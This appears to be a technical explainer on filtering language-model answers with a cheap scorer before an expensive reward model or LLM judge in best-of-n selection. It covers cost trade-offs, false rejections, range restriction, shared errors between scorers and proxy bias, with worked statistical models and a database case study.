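# Filtering candidates with a cheap scorer before an expensive reward model, and how such two-stage selection fails

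## How two-stage selection works and where errors enter

Two-stage selection is a way to pick the best of many candidates when careful scoring takes too much compute to apply to all of them. A fast, rough scorer rates every candidate. A slower, more accurate scorer then rates only the highest-rated candidates, and the system returns the one that scores highest in this second stage. Search engines rank documents this way, and the same design can choose among answers from a language model.

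A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. Best-of-n samples n answers, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, describe the method as widely used and note that additional samples bring diminishing returns. Developers also use it to make training data. Wang, Xu and Chan (2026), in *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models*, cite the technical reports for Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 language models, whose developers sampled several answers to each training prompt, scored them, and kept only the top one for the next round of training.

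### What scoring costs

The score usually comes from a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers, and training pushes that answer's score above the other's. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes the common design, in which a language model processes the prompt and answer together and a final layer turns the model's internal state into a single score. Scoring takes one pass through the model and produces no text.

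An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, often after writing out its reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these judges, which are not trained for the task, from generative reward models, which are trained for it and write out a judgement before stating a preference. The expense comes from generating this text. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) allowed its judges up to 32,000 tokens per scoring call.

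Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the computation and time that two scorers need. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A small reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the solutions using about 2% as much computation as writing them had taken. Heimdall, a judge that reasons in writing about each solution, used over 50% more computation than writing them had taken, and nearly 76 times as much as the small reward model. The small model took 1.66 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds (nearly an hour) when it checked each solution twice.

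A scorer that handles answers one at a time needs compute in proportion to their number. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that instead scores all the answers in a single pass, with nearly constant latency from 2 to 16 answers. But a judge that writes pages about every answer still needs more compute for each additional one.

### The procedure

The obvious economy is to spend the expensive scores only on answers with a fair chance of winning:

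1. The language model generates N answers, the candidate pool.
2. The cheap scorer rates all N.
3. The system keeps the K answers with the highest cheap scores, the shortlist, and discards the rest.
4. The reference scorer, usually a large reward model or an LLM judge, rates the K answers on the shortlist.
5. The system returns the answer with the highest reference score.

If one cheap score costs c and one reference score costs C, the scoring bill is

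N·c + K·C

where reference scores for the whole pool would cost N·C. Take N = 100, K = 10 and a cheap score at 1% of the reference cost. The cheap pass costs 1 unit and the reference scores cost 10, which makes 11 units against 100. As a fraction of the full bill this is c/C + K/N, and K/N dominates. A cheap scorer that cost nothing at all would save one more unit, while halving the shortlist would save five. A designer who needs to cut costs will therefore cut K, and a generous K is also what protects good answers from the cheap scorer's mistakes.

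A compute ratio of 1% between the two scorers is realistic; for the pair that Montgomery and colleagues measured, it was about 1.3%. But the formula leaves out the computation used to generate the answers. Montgomery and colleagues compared their scorers as alternatives and did not run them in sequence, but we can roughly estimate the savings from their figures. If the small model had cut the 32 solutions to 4, and Heimdall had checked each of those once, scoring would have used about 14% of the computation of checking all 32 with Heimdall. Total computation, including generation, would have fallen only by about half.

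The cheap scorer and the expensive reward model both only estimate the true value that selection is meant to maximise, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a person would approve of it. Their scores are proxies, quantities that a system optimises in place of that true value.

### Kinds of cheap scorer

Almost any score that is quick to compute can serve as the first stage, and the crudest are rules about length and format. Wang and colleagues fit a small decision tree to features such as response length, symbol density and formatting, and run it on an ordinary processor before the reward model. Whether such features help predict quality depends on the task. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that they barely helped on grade-school mathematics problems, where choosing among 32 answers by format alone gave 21.3% correct, compared with 20.9% with no selection.

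Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, under a language model, and takes one pass over a finished answer to compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025) ranks answers by a closely related quantity, a calibrated log-likelihood, and estimates that settling ties by generating more text would take more computation by roughly a factor of the answer's length in tokens. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a model's confidence in a similar way, sending only the model's most confident reasoning to an LLM judge.

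Embedding classifiers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which embeddings go with good candidates. Wang and colleagues cite work by Chung and colleagues that filters and ranks text this way, and add that the gain depends on the quality of the embeddings and on reusing them enough to justify the computation.

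A small reward model is the most direct substitute for a large one. *TrajSelector* (2025) scores reasoning with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, while the methods it compares against use 7 billion parameters. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) trained a 400-million-parameter scorer to imitate the combined output of several much larger ones, and it kept 98.2% of their performance.

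Partial answers can be scored earliest. Speculative Rejection, a method by Sun and colleagues that Jacobson and colleagues summarise, scores answers while the model is still writing them, uses those scores to predict the final ones, and stops generating the answers predicted to score poorly. This reduces the computation needed for generation, which a filter on finished answers cannot do.

### Shortlists, thresholds and escalation

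The procedure above fixes the size of the shortlist. For example, the first stage of *ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, scores each retrieved text by giving equal weight to its word overlap with the query and its earlier retrieval score. It then caps the number of texts that go on to embedding comparison and then to a stronger model. In search, the expensive stage often works on 50 to 1,000 documents, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026). A fixed K makes the amount of computation predictable, but the first stage then passes on K candidates regardless of how many good ones the pool contains.

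With a fixed score threshold, every candidate above the threshold goes on to the reward model, so the number of candidates and the amount of computation vary with the pool. The threshold has to mean the same thing for every prompt. However, Jacobson and colleagues point out that reward models trained on comparisons learn only which answers to the same prompt are better than others, so a raw score of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for the next. They convert each score into the probability that a new answer to the same prompt would score lower. Another remedy is calibration, which means that scores, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of success. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be right.

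A filter can only remove candidates, but in an escalation scheme the first scorer may also accept them. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define a policy that accepts each answer, rejects it, or calls the strong verifier. They prove that if the first scorer's score is calibrated, some optimal policy rejects answers that score below one threshold, accepts those above a higher threshold, and calls the strong verifier for those in between.

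In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built an escalation scheme for deciding whether documents fit a description, and they illustrate its costs with made-up prices. A small model first reads an extract, which costs 1 unit. If its confidence is too low, it reads the full document for 3 more units. Escalating to a strong model costs another 20. A document that goes through every step costs 24 units, more than sending it straight to the strong model, so the scheme saves money only if enough documents stop early.

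Filtering and escalation apply the reference scorer to different candidates. Filtering applies it to the candidates that the first-stage scorer ranks highest, so the reference scorer has scored every answer the system returns. Escalation uses it for candidates with middling first-stage scores, where the first scorer is uncertain, so a wrong answer with a very high first-stage score reaches the user unchecked.

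### The recall ceiling

The reference scorer cannot choose candidates that the first stage removed. Shah and colleagues call this limit the recall ceiling, where recall is the share of relevant items that a stage lets through. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line proof: the final selection is a subset of the shortlist, so it cannot contain more relevant items than the shortlist does.

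For best-of-n the result is sharper. Let a* be the answer with the highest reference score in the whole pool. If the reference scorer rates each answer separately and consistently, and there are no ties, then two-stage selection returns a* exactly when a* is on the shortlist, because nothing else there can beat it. The rate at which the two-stage procedure reproduces full scoring is then simply the rate at which the cheap scorer keeps a*. (A judge that compares answers with one another may pass over a* even when it is on the list.)

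The first stage can severely limit what the second can achieve. Okite and colleagues built a test in which an assistant must find, among 200 past conversations, one that reveals something relevant about the user, such as their age, even though the conversation is about a subject unrelated to the question. On the 895 hardest queries, a standard search by embedding similarity put a relevant conversation in its top five 0.67% of the time, so a second stage choosing from those five could not succeed more often than that.

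The candidate pool also limits how accurate selection can be. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers reached 77.2%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 was right.

### Three sources of error

A false rejection occurs when the first-stage scorer discards a candidate that the reference scorer would have chosen or accepted. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports a high rate of false rejections for a test of mathematical optimisation models that language models write from word problems. The test, from earlier work by Lian and colleagues, pushes one quantity in a model to an extreme and flags the model as faulty if the optimum moves by less than 5%. Li and Hai ran a reimplementation of it on 326 correct models, and it flagged 54.9% of them. A correct model can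 fail this test when a constraint has slack. For example, if the best plan never comes near a capacity limit, changing that limit may hardly move the optimum.

Li and Hai's own tests, which they derived from optimisation theory, flagged none of the correct models but caught only 56.1% of the core formulation errors. That may well be the better trade-off for a first stage, because a good candidate that the filter discards gets no second check. A bad candidate that passes takes up a place on the shortlist, but the reference scorer still evaluates it. A false rejection does less harm when the next-best answer is nearly as good.

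The reference scorer also makes errors, and selection magnifies them because each additional wrong answer could mistakenly get a high score. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measured this effect by flipping a perfect verifier's verdicts. Accuracy when selecting from 32 answers fell from 77.2% to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, and to 28.7% with 30% flipped. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a related weakness in LLM judges, which were less accurate at picking a verified answer from a set than at comparing it with a single alternative.

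According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n selects answers with high scores but low quality when there are many candidates. This is overoptimisation, which means selecting or training so hard on a proxy that the true value levels off or falls. Experiments on overoptimisation use a gold reward model as a stand-in for the true value. They use KL divergence, in nats, to measure how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original model's.

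Agreement with the reference scorer and agreement with the truth need separate measurements. For yes-or-no decisions, He and colleagues show that accuracy against the truth is at least accuracy against the reference minus the reference's error rate. If a first-stage scorer matches its reference on 95% of documents and the reference is wrong on 8%, the scorer's guaranteed accuracy against the truth is only 87%.

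A shared error is a mistake that both scorers make about the same candidate. If both overrate long, confident answers, the filter passes a wrong one, the reference scorer also scores it highly, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Shared errors also make the filter look more accurate than it is, because comparing it with the reference scorer cannot reveal mistakes they both make. A small model trained to imitate the reference scorer is especially prone to shared errors.

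In an experiment separate from their conversation search, Okite and colleagues had stronger models rank 30 candidates that always included the right conversation. On the hardest queries, GPT-5.4-mini put it in the top ten 8.2% of the time, compared with about a third for a random ordering. The embedding search and the stronger model both favoured conversations on the same subject as the query, so the second stage repeated the first stage's mistake.

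It is unclear how much choosing different models would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or are individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models as judges of preference and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A cheap scorer of a different type may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Even at high reasoning effort, LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and a cascade from another decision model to LLM judges gained little.

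### Why false rejections leave no trace

With N = 100 and K = 10, an ordinary log of one request contains 100 cheap scores, 10 reference scores and the winner. If the cheap scorer passes a poor answer, that answer's low reference score appears in the log. If the cheap scorer discards the best answer, the log contains only that answer's low cheap score, which is the score that needs checking. Kiyani and colleagues include this limit in their formal setting, where every answer has a strong verdict in principle, but the system observes it only when it calls the strong verifier.

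The logged scores can be misleading. Cutting the shortlist from ten answers to five reduces the number of reward model calls and, if the cheap score predicts the reference score at all, raises the shortlist's average reference score. But it also excludes more of the best answers. The winners' average score will drop slightly, but a run of harder prompts would produce the same drop. Retraining the cheap scorer on the logged reference scores doesn't solve the problem, because the log includes those scores only for answers the cheap scorer already rated highly.

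Finding false rejections requires computing reference scores that the procedure was designed to avoid. In the example above, scoring the whole pool on a random 1% of requests would add an average of 0.9 units per request to the existing 11.

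## A worked model of how filter errors reach the final choice

Real logs lack reference scores for the candidates that the filter discarded, but a mathematical model can include them. Suppose that the cheap scores and the reference scores each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average answer to that prompt. The pool contains 100 candidates, and the filter shortlists 10. The two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among answers to the same prompt, which can differ greatly from a correlation computed across many prompts.

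A correlation of 0.5 describes a mediocre but realistic filter. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, give a formula that converts a correlation r into pairwise accuracy, the chance that a scorer ranks two random candidates in the right order:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of r = 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of two in three pairs. Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic to predict which of two machine-learning programs will perform better when run. It was right on 79.4% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.80. An LLM judge from earlier work was right on 61.5% of pairs, which corresponds to 0.35.

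### What the filter costs

Scoring all 100 candidates returns an answer whose reference score is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while scoring ten picked at random returns one about 1.54 above it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists these values for the largest of 100 and 10 normal draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) confirms the first value. It gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws, and by symmetry the expected maximum is half of that.

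The filter can discard the candidate with the highest reference score, here called the favourite. Since the correlation is 0.5, the favourite's cheap score averages half of 2.51, or 1.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The cutoff for the top ten cheap scores is about 1.28. Because the favourite's average is so close to the cutoff, the filter discards it about 51% of the time. *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate* describes a general treatment by Yeo and David (1984), who calculated the probability that the items with the highest first scores include the k best.

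The winner's score falls by much less than this might suggest. Each candidate's reference score is 0.5 times its cheap score plus an independent part. The ten survivors have an average cheap score of 1.73, so their reference scores average 0.865. Those reference scores still vary with a standard deviation of 0.89, nearly as much as in the whole pool, and the best of ten draws is about 1.54 standard deviations above their mean:

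0.865 + 0.89 × 1.54 ≈ 2.24

The filter cuts reference calls by 90% and lowers the winner's expected reference score from 2.51 to 2.24. When it discards the candidate with the highest reference score, the average loss is about half a standard deviation, because another strong candidate usually survives. Nagaraja and David (1994) derived the full distribution of the winner's reference score, including for normally distributed pairs, in *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics*.

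| Shortlist size K | Chance the favourite survives | Winner's reference score | Best of K random candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 33% | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 49% | 2.24 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 68% | 2.38 | 1.87 |
| 100 (no filter) | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Doubling the shortlist from 10 to 20 doubles the reference calls and recovers about half of the loss. *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics* (Joshi and Nagaraja, 1995) shows how to choose the shortlist size K so that the best score on the shortlist comes close to the best in the whole sample.

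Which column matters depends on the task. If the second-best answer is nearly as good as the best, saving 90 reference calls justifies a loss of 0.27 standard deviations. If only one answer in the pool is correct and the reference scorer would have found it, the survival rate matters, and a filter that drops the correct answer half the time is a bad one.

A more accurate cheap scorer improves both columns. With a shortlist of ten, a filter as accurate as the LLM judge (correlation 0.35) keeps the favourite about a third of the time, and the winner scores 2.07. A filter as accurate as ForeCritic (correlation 0.80) keeps it about 85% of the time, and the winner scores 2.47.

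The cheap scorer does poorly if it makes the final choice itself. Lee and colleagues prove that in this model, picking the candidate with the highest score from one scorer gives an expected gain of

correlation × spread of the values × expected maximum of n normal draws

For our cheap scorer and 100 candidates, that is 0.5 × 1 × 2.51, or 1.25, which is less than the reference scorer achieves with ten random candidates. Adding candidates helps slowly because the expected maximum grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 61.5% pairwise accuracy would need 907 candidates to match what a judge with 79.4% accuracy gets from 8. They warn that this result depends on idealised assumptions, since normal values have no upper limit, a scorer that compares pairs may not produce a consistent ranking, and generating more candidates takes more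 compute.

### Survivors make the filter look worse than it is

Only the candidates that pass the filter get both scores, so a developer will probably judge the cheap scorer on those candidates. The two scores correlate much less among them than in the full pool.

Statisticians call this range restriction. The filter keeps only high cheap scores, so the survivors' cheap scores lie close together: their standard deviation is about 0.41, compared with 1 in the pool. The independent part of the reference score has lost none of its spread. If s is the ratio of the cheap score's standard deviation after filtering to its value before, the correlation among survivors is

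r × s / √(1 − r² + r² × s²)

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.41, this gives a correlation of 0.23, or a pairwise accuracy of about 57%. The filter raises the winner's score from 1.54 with a random shortlist to 2.24, but a developer who saw only the pairwise accuracy could easily conclude that the filter is barely better than a coin toss and remove it. A single shortlist of ten is even less informative, because about a quarter of such shortlists would show a negative correlation by chance.

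Range restriction also distorts comparisons between filters. Suppose the developer tests a second cheap scorer on the same survivors. Across all candidates, it also has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference score, but its errors are independent of the first scorer's. Its correlation among those survivors would be about 0.46, twice that of the first scorer. It looks far better only because it didn't choose the shortlist. If the developer switched to it, its correlation among the new survivors would fall to 0.23.

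The log contains cheap scores for the entire pool, so s is known and the formula can be reversed to convert a correlation of 0.23 among survivors back to 0.5 in the full pool. This correction assumes that the two scores have the same linear relationship, with the same scatter, below the cutoff as above it. If the cheap scorer gives very low scores to one type of excellent answer, the filter removes those answers and the corrected correlation will be wrong.

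The average quality of the survivors can also mislead when the filter uses a fixed score threshold instead of a fixed K. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) proves that at a fixed selection rate, scaling down a scorer's errors never makes the selected group worse. At a fixed threshold, however, larger errors can raise the group's average quality. For example, if a threshold would pass 85% of candidates with perfect scores, growing errors push more candidates below it than above it, and many of those that drop out are only just good enough. By Lu and Smits's formula for normal scores, the average quality of the selected candidates rises from 0.274 standard deviations above the mean to a peak of 0.284, where the filter passes only 80% of candidates. The average improves slightly even though the filter has become less accurate and rejects more good candidates. When errors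 are independent of quality, this happens only for thresholds that would pass more than about 80% of candidates if there were no errors.

### When the reference score is not the true value

So far the model has measured success by the reference score. Now let the reference score combine the true value with a bias, such as a preference for long, confident answers:

reference score = 0.8 × true value + 0.6 × bias

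The true value and the bias are independent, each with standard deviation 1. The reference score then also has standard deviation 1, and its correlation with the true value is 0.8, so it is a fairly good scorer.

Compare two cheap scorers. The first tracks the true value and has nothing to do with the bias:

cheap score = 0.625 × true value + independent noise

The second tracks the bias and contains no information about the true value:

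cheap score = 0.833 × bias + independent noise

In both cases the noise brings the standard deviation up to 1. The first scorer's correlation with the reference score is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the second's is 0.833 × 0.6 = 0.5. With 100 candidates and a shortlist of 10, the winners look like this on average:

| Selection method | Reference score | True value | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference scorer on all 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
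| Filter that tracks the true value | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.04 |
| Filter that tracks the bias | 2.24 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Reference scorer on 10 at random | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.92 |

With the filter that tracks the true value, the winner's true value is as high as when the reference scorer rates every candidate. The winner's reference score falls by 0.27, but all of that drop is in the bias. The survivors already have an average true value of 1.08 when they reach the second stage, and the cheap scorer's errors are unrelated to the reference scorer's.

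With the filter that tracks the bias, the survivors have an average true value of 0, the same as the pool. The reference scorer then has to find a good answer among ten that are ordinary in quality and heavily biased. (The result is still a little better than with ten random candidates, because the survivors have similar amounts of bias, so differences in their reference scores depend more on their quality.)

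The means, standard deviations and correlation of the two scores are the same for both filters. These values completely determine a joint normal distribution, so no amount of data on the scores can distinguish the filters. The filters therefore keep the favourite equally often, show the same correlation among survivors and produce winners with the same average reference score. Even full scoring of randomly chosen requests, which reveals false rejections, would not distinguish them.

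Choosing the filter that agrees best with the reference scorer can mean choosing the worse filter. Suppose the second cheap scorer measured the bias perfectly, as a word count might if the bias were purely a preference for length. Its correlation with the reference score would rise to 0.6, and a developer choosing by agreement would pick it over the filter that tracks the true value. The winning candidate's reference score would then be 2.34 rather than 2.24, but its true value would be 1.48 rather than 2.02.

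The difference grows with the size of the pool. When the shortlist stays at ten and the number of candidates rises from 100 to 1,000, the winner's reference score climbs from 2.24 to about 2.68 with either filter. The winner's true value climbs from 2.02 to 2.56 with the filter that tracks the true value, but only from 1.39 to 1.40 with the filter in the table that tracks the bias. The second result is overoptimisation caused by the cheap stage. When the reference scorer rates every candidate in this model, the true value keeps rising with the size of the pool, because a proxy equal to the true value plus independent normal noise at worst slows the gains.

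Telling the two filters apart requires some measurement of the true value, such as human judgements or verified answers. In the model, the winners' true values differ by 0.63 on average between the two filters and vary by roughly that much from prompt to prompt, so a few dozen accurately labelled winners from each filter would probably be enough. Real labels contain errors, so more of them would be needed.

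Labels would also show how to use the cheap score in the second stage. The best estimate of an answer's true value, given both scores, is

0.65 × reference score + 0.30 × cheap score

for the scorer that tracks the true value, and

1.07 × reference score − 0.53 × cheap score

for the one that tracks the bias. The second cheap score is useful as a correction to subtract, and as a filter it does harm. Its correlation with the reference score is positive in both cases and gives no hint of the sign.

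### When an added stage makes selection worse

In the normal model, the filter that tracks the true value would return an answer with a true value of 1.57 if it made the final choice alone, and adding the reference scorer as a second stage raises this to 2.02. However, *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) proves that adding an accurate second stage can also make the result worse.

In their example, a government has preventive treatment for 5% of a population and wants to give it to the people at highest risk. Risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simple test measures each person's risk with an error spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The one-stage policy treats the 5% with the highest results. A more accurate test then becomes available, with errors between −0.2 and 0.2. The two-stage policy gives this second test to the 10% with the highest results on the first, then treats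 the half of them with the highest results on the second. The people it treats have a lower average risk than those treated under the one-stage policy.

The loss in this example is small. The set-up implies an average risk among those treated of about 0.925 after one test and 0.922 after two. Giving everyone only the better test would have raised the average to 0.933, and perfect information would have raised it to 0.975. When 3% of people can be treated and 6% get the second test, the one-stage policy is better in a stronger sense, called first-order stochastic dominance. For any risk threshold, the share of treated people above it is at least as large under the one-stage policy as under the two-stage policy.

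Lagziel and Lehrer call the cause self-induced slack. The final number of places is fixed, so for the second test to reject anyone, the first must let more people through, and these extra people have lower scores. The people who pass a strict first test also have similar risks, because nearly all are close to the maximum of 1. An error of up to 0.2 is small compared with the range of risk in the whole population but large compared with the range among those who pass. The second test is therefore worse at separating them than its accuracy on the whole population would suggest, and it rejects some people whom the first test had correctly ranked highest.

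The general theorem covers any distribution of values and errors that has a positive density over a bounded interval, provided the errors are independent of the values and of each other. Each stage passes everyone above a threshold, and the second stage ignores the first score. Lagziel and Lehrer first consider two stages with equally accurate tests and the same threshold. They prove that one stage dominates two when the final share selected is small enough.

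They then let the tests and thresholds differ. The result still holds for a second test with very small errors, provided that this test passes neither almost everyone nor almost no one who reaches it. How small the selected share must be depends on the errors. A more accurate second test is still useful among closely matched survivors, so I expect that selection must be far stricter before such a test does harm.

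The reverse holds when a large enough share of candidates is selected: two equally accurate stages with a common threshold then select better than one. In the treatment example, this happens once more than about 70% of people can be treated. The thresholds are then so low that a high-risk person is in no danger of failing either test, while a low-risk person passes only if both tests overestimate their risk. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that as the number of stages grows, with the overall selected share fixed, the outcome approaches perfect selection even if every stage is equally noisy, because each stage needs to remove only a few of the worst candidates. Adding one stage may therefore make selection worse even where adding many would improve it. This depends on errors being independent across stages, which is unlikely in a chain of similar language models.

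This kind of screening accepts everyone above a final threshold and is judged by the whole accepted group, but best-of-n returns one answer, and the order of the shortlist matters only at the top. The theorem also compares the two-stage procedure with the first test alone, whereas a reward-model filter is usually compared with applying the reference scorer to every candidate.

The most important difference is that the normal model has no upper limit on quality. Candidates with very high cheap scores still vary widely in true value, so there are always differences for the second stage to detect. As the pool grows with K fixed, the average cheap score of the top ten gradually approaches that of the single highest. The loss in average cheap score from letting ten through therefore shrinks towards zero, while the second stage's contribution does not. In a large enough pool, any second scorer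 that adds some independent information about the true value will help, which is the opposite of the theorem's result for strict selection with bounded values. Tasks where many candidates are close to a perfect score are more like Lagziel and Lehrer's setting than the normal model.

A pool of 100 is not always large enough for the second stage to help. Suppose the cheap scorer has a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, the second scorer has a correlation of only 0.5, and their errors are independent. Selecting with the cheap scorer alone gives an answer with a true value of 2.01, and adding the second stage lowers this to 1.77. If both scorers have a correlation of 0.8, the second stage raises the true value slightly, from 2.01 to 2.10.

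In both settings, the harm comes from discarding the first score. A procedure that kept both scores and weighted them properly would do at least as well on average as one that used the first score alone, because it could give the second score zero weight.

### Candidates with noisier scores

The model so far also assumes that the cheap scorer is equally reliable for every candidate. In practice, a small reward model's scores might be accurate for short answers and erratic for long ones, even if they are right on average for both. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in hiring and university admissions. Its candidates belong to two groups with the same distribution of true quality, and the evaluator's estimates are unbiased for both but noisier for one.

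It has been proved that if fewer than half of the candidates can pass, ranking by estimated quality selects a larger share of the group with noisier estimates than of the other group. Noise spreads estimates in both directions, so the noisier group has more of the very highest scores and more of the very lowest. Because of those low scores, ranking selects a smaller share of the noisier group if more than half can pass. Shortlists usually take far fewer than half of the candidates, so they usually favor the noisier group.

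The effect can be very large. In one set-up from Emelianov and colleagues, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 40% of candidates belong to a noisy group whose scoring errors have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 0.2 for the other group. If a tenth of all candidates pass the filter, the model implies that about 23% of the noisy group gets through but only about 1% of the other group, so the noisy group fills about 93% of the places. The noisy candidates who pass are on average only 0.4 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, compared with 2.6 for those who pass from the other group. These figures are for a very large population, but when Emelianov and colleagues simulated two-stage selection from 100 candidates 10,000 times, the average quality was close to the large-population prediction.

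One remedy is to select the same share of each group. Emelianov and colleagues prove that this raises the average quality of the selected candidates whenever the selection rate is not exactly one half. In the example, it more than doubles the average, from about 0.57 to 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. The proof assumes that the groups have equal true quality. When Emelianov and colleagues added artificial noise to real examination results, in which the groups' scores differed, equal shares caused a loss of around 2% in some cases where the noise levels were similar.

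A developer who knows how noisy the scores are can instead shrink each one towards the mean. The expected quality of a candidate, measured from the average, is its estimated quality multiplied by

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the error)

In the example, the multiplier is 0.1 for the noisy group and 0.96 for the other, so an estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.3 in the first group and about 2.9 in the second.

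This correction is the right one for choosing a single winner directly from the cheap scores. A shortlist is different because the reference scorer will score the candidates again and only the best one matters. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020), which studies how to choose k items to maximize the expected value of the best one, gives an example of a group with higher individual averages but a lower expected maximum. The same can happen here. If ten candidates are each certain to have a quality of 1.0, the best also has a quality of 1.0. Ten candidates from the noisy group with estimates of 3 have an expected quality of only 0.3 each, but their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.95 around that value, so the best of the ten averages about 1.8. *Hitting the High Notes* cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghu that suggests a better way to rank candidates for a shortlist of k, which is to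 score each by its expected value in the top 1/k of its possible outcomes. The resulting shortlist has an expected maximum within a constant factor of the best possible.

This helps explain the mixed results that Emelianov and colleagues found for two-stage selection with a second stage that measures true quality exactly. Equal shares improve the outcome when the shortlist is only slightly longer than the final selection, or when it includes more than half of the pool. In between, they can do slight harm. When a tenth of candidates were finally selected, the loss was at most 2%, for shortlists of roughly 20% to 50% of the pool. A long enough shortlist has room for the noisy group's failures, and the second stage removes them. If the reference scorer is also erratic on the same candidates, it will remove fewer of those failures and may return one of them as the winner.

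## Case: a small model that decides which answers a reward model will score

Some databases can run a language model inside an ordinary query, for example to find every customer review that complains about late delivery. Calling the model once per row is slow and expensive. Google Cloud's BigQuery and AlloyDB databases can replace most of these calls with a very small model tuned to that query. The company reports that quality sometimes stays the same, sometimes drops slightly and occasionally improves.

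Wang and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. In database terms, best-of-n is a query that sorts answers by reward score and keeps the top ones. Their setting is the Llama 3 training loop, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the best answers. For each question, a generator writes 32 answers, and scoring all of them with the reward model identifies the one with the highest reward. The study measures the quality of the selected answers, not of a model fine-tuned on them.

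The questions are 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 591 programming tasks, and 2,000 general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is the reward model for mathematics and code, and UltraRM-13B is the reward model for general instructions. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 generate the answers.

### How the filter works

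The cheap scorer is a decision tree, which sorts answers into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests (is the answer longer than 200 words?) and predicts the same score for everything in a group. The procedure has five steps:

1. The reward model scores all 32 answers to a random 5% or 10% of the questions.
2. The decision tree learns to predict those scores from 23 surface features, such as length, the density of equations, the variety of the vocabulary, and whether the text contains a marker that introduces a final answer.
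3. For every other question, the tree predicts the scores of all 32 answers.
4. If the 32 predictions are close together, the system returns one answer at random and makes no reward-model calls. Wang and colleagues call this step the variance gate.
5. Otherwise the answers with predictions above a threshold go to the reward model, and the highest-scoring one wins. If no answer clears the threshold, all 32 go.

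The system sets both cut-offs from the scored sample. The gate is active only for mathematics and code, and only with generators whose answers score well on average, which excludes Mistral. Its cut-off is the 99th percentile of the spread in predictions, so where it is active, about 99 questions in 100 never reach the reward model. Elsewhere the system uses only the threshold, which it sets at the 60th percentile of predicted scores.

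### Calls saved and quality kept

The call counts in this table include calls for the training sample. Quality is the percentage of correct answers for mathematics and code, and the average reward score for general instructions. The last column is the share of questions on which the filter returned the same answer as full scoring, or one with an equal reward score.

| Task | Generator | Calls, % of full scoring | Quality with filter | Quality with full scoring | Same answer, % |
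| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 6.26 | 94.21 | 94.95 | 4.84 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.23 | 91.16 | 92.95 | 3.16 |
| Mathematics | Mistral-7B | 46.19 | 75.56 | 78.78 | 54.56 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 5.18 | 95.26 | 96.95 | 3.37 |
| Code | Qwen3-8B | 10.26 | 79.14 | 80.45 | 49.06 |
| Code | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.18 | 66.49 | 75.04 | 19.25 |
| Code | Mistral-7B | 44.35 | 53.57 | 58.65 | 36.47 |
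| Code | Qwen3-32B | 5.60 | 85.20 | 86.45 | 43.32 |
| General | Qwen3-8B | 84.90 | 5.69 | 6.09 | 85.44 |
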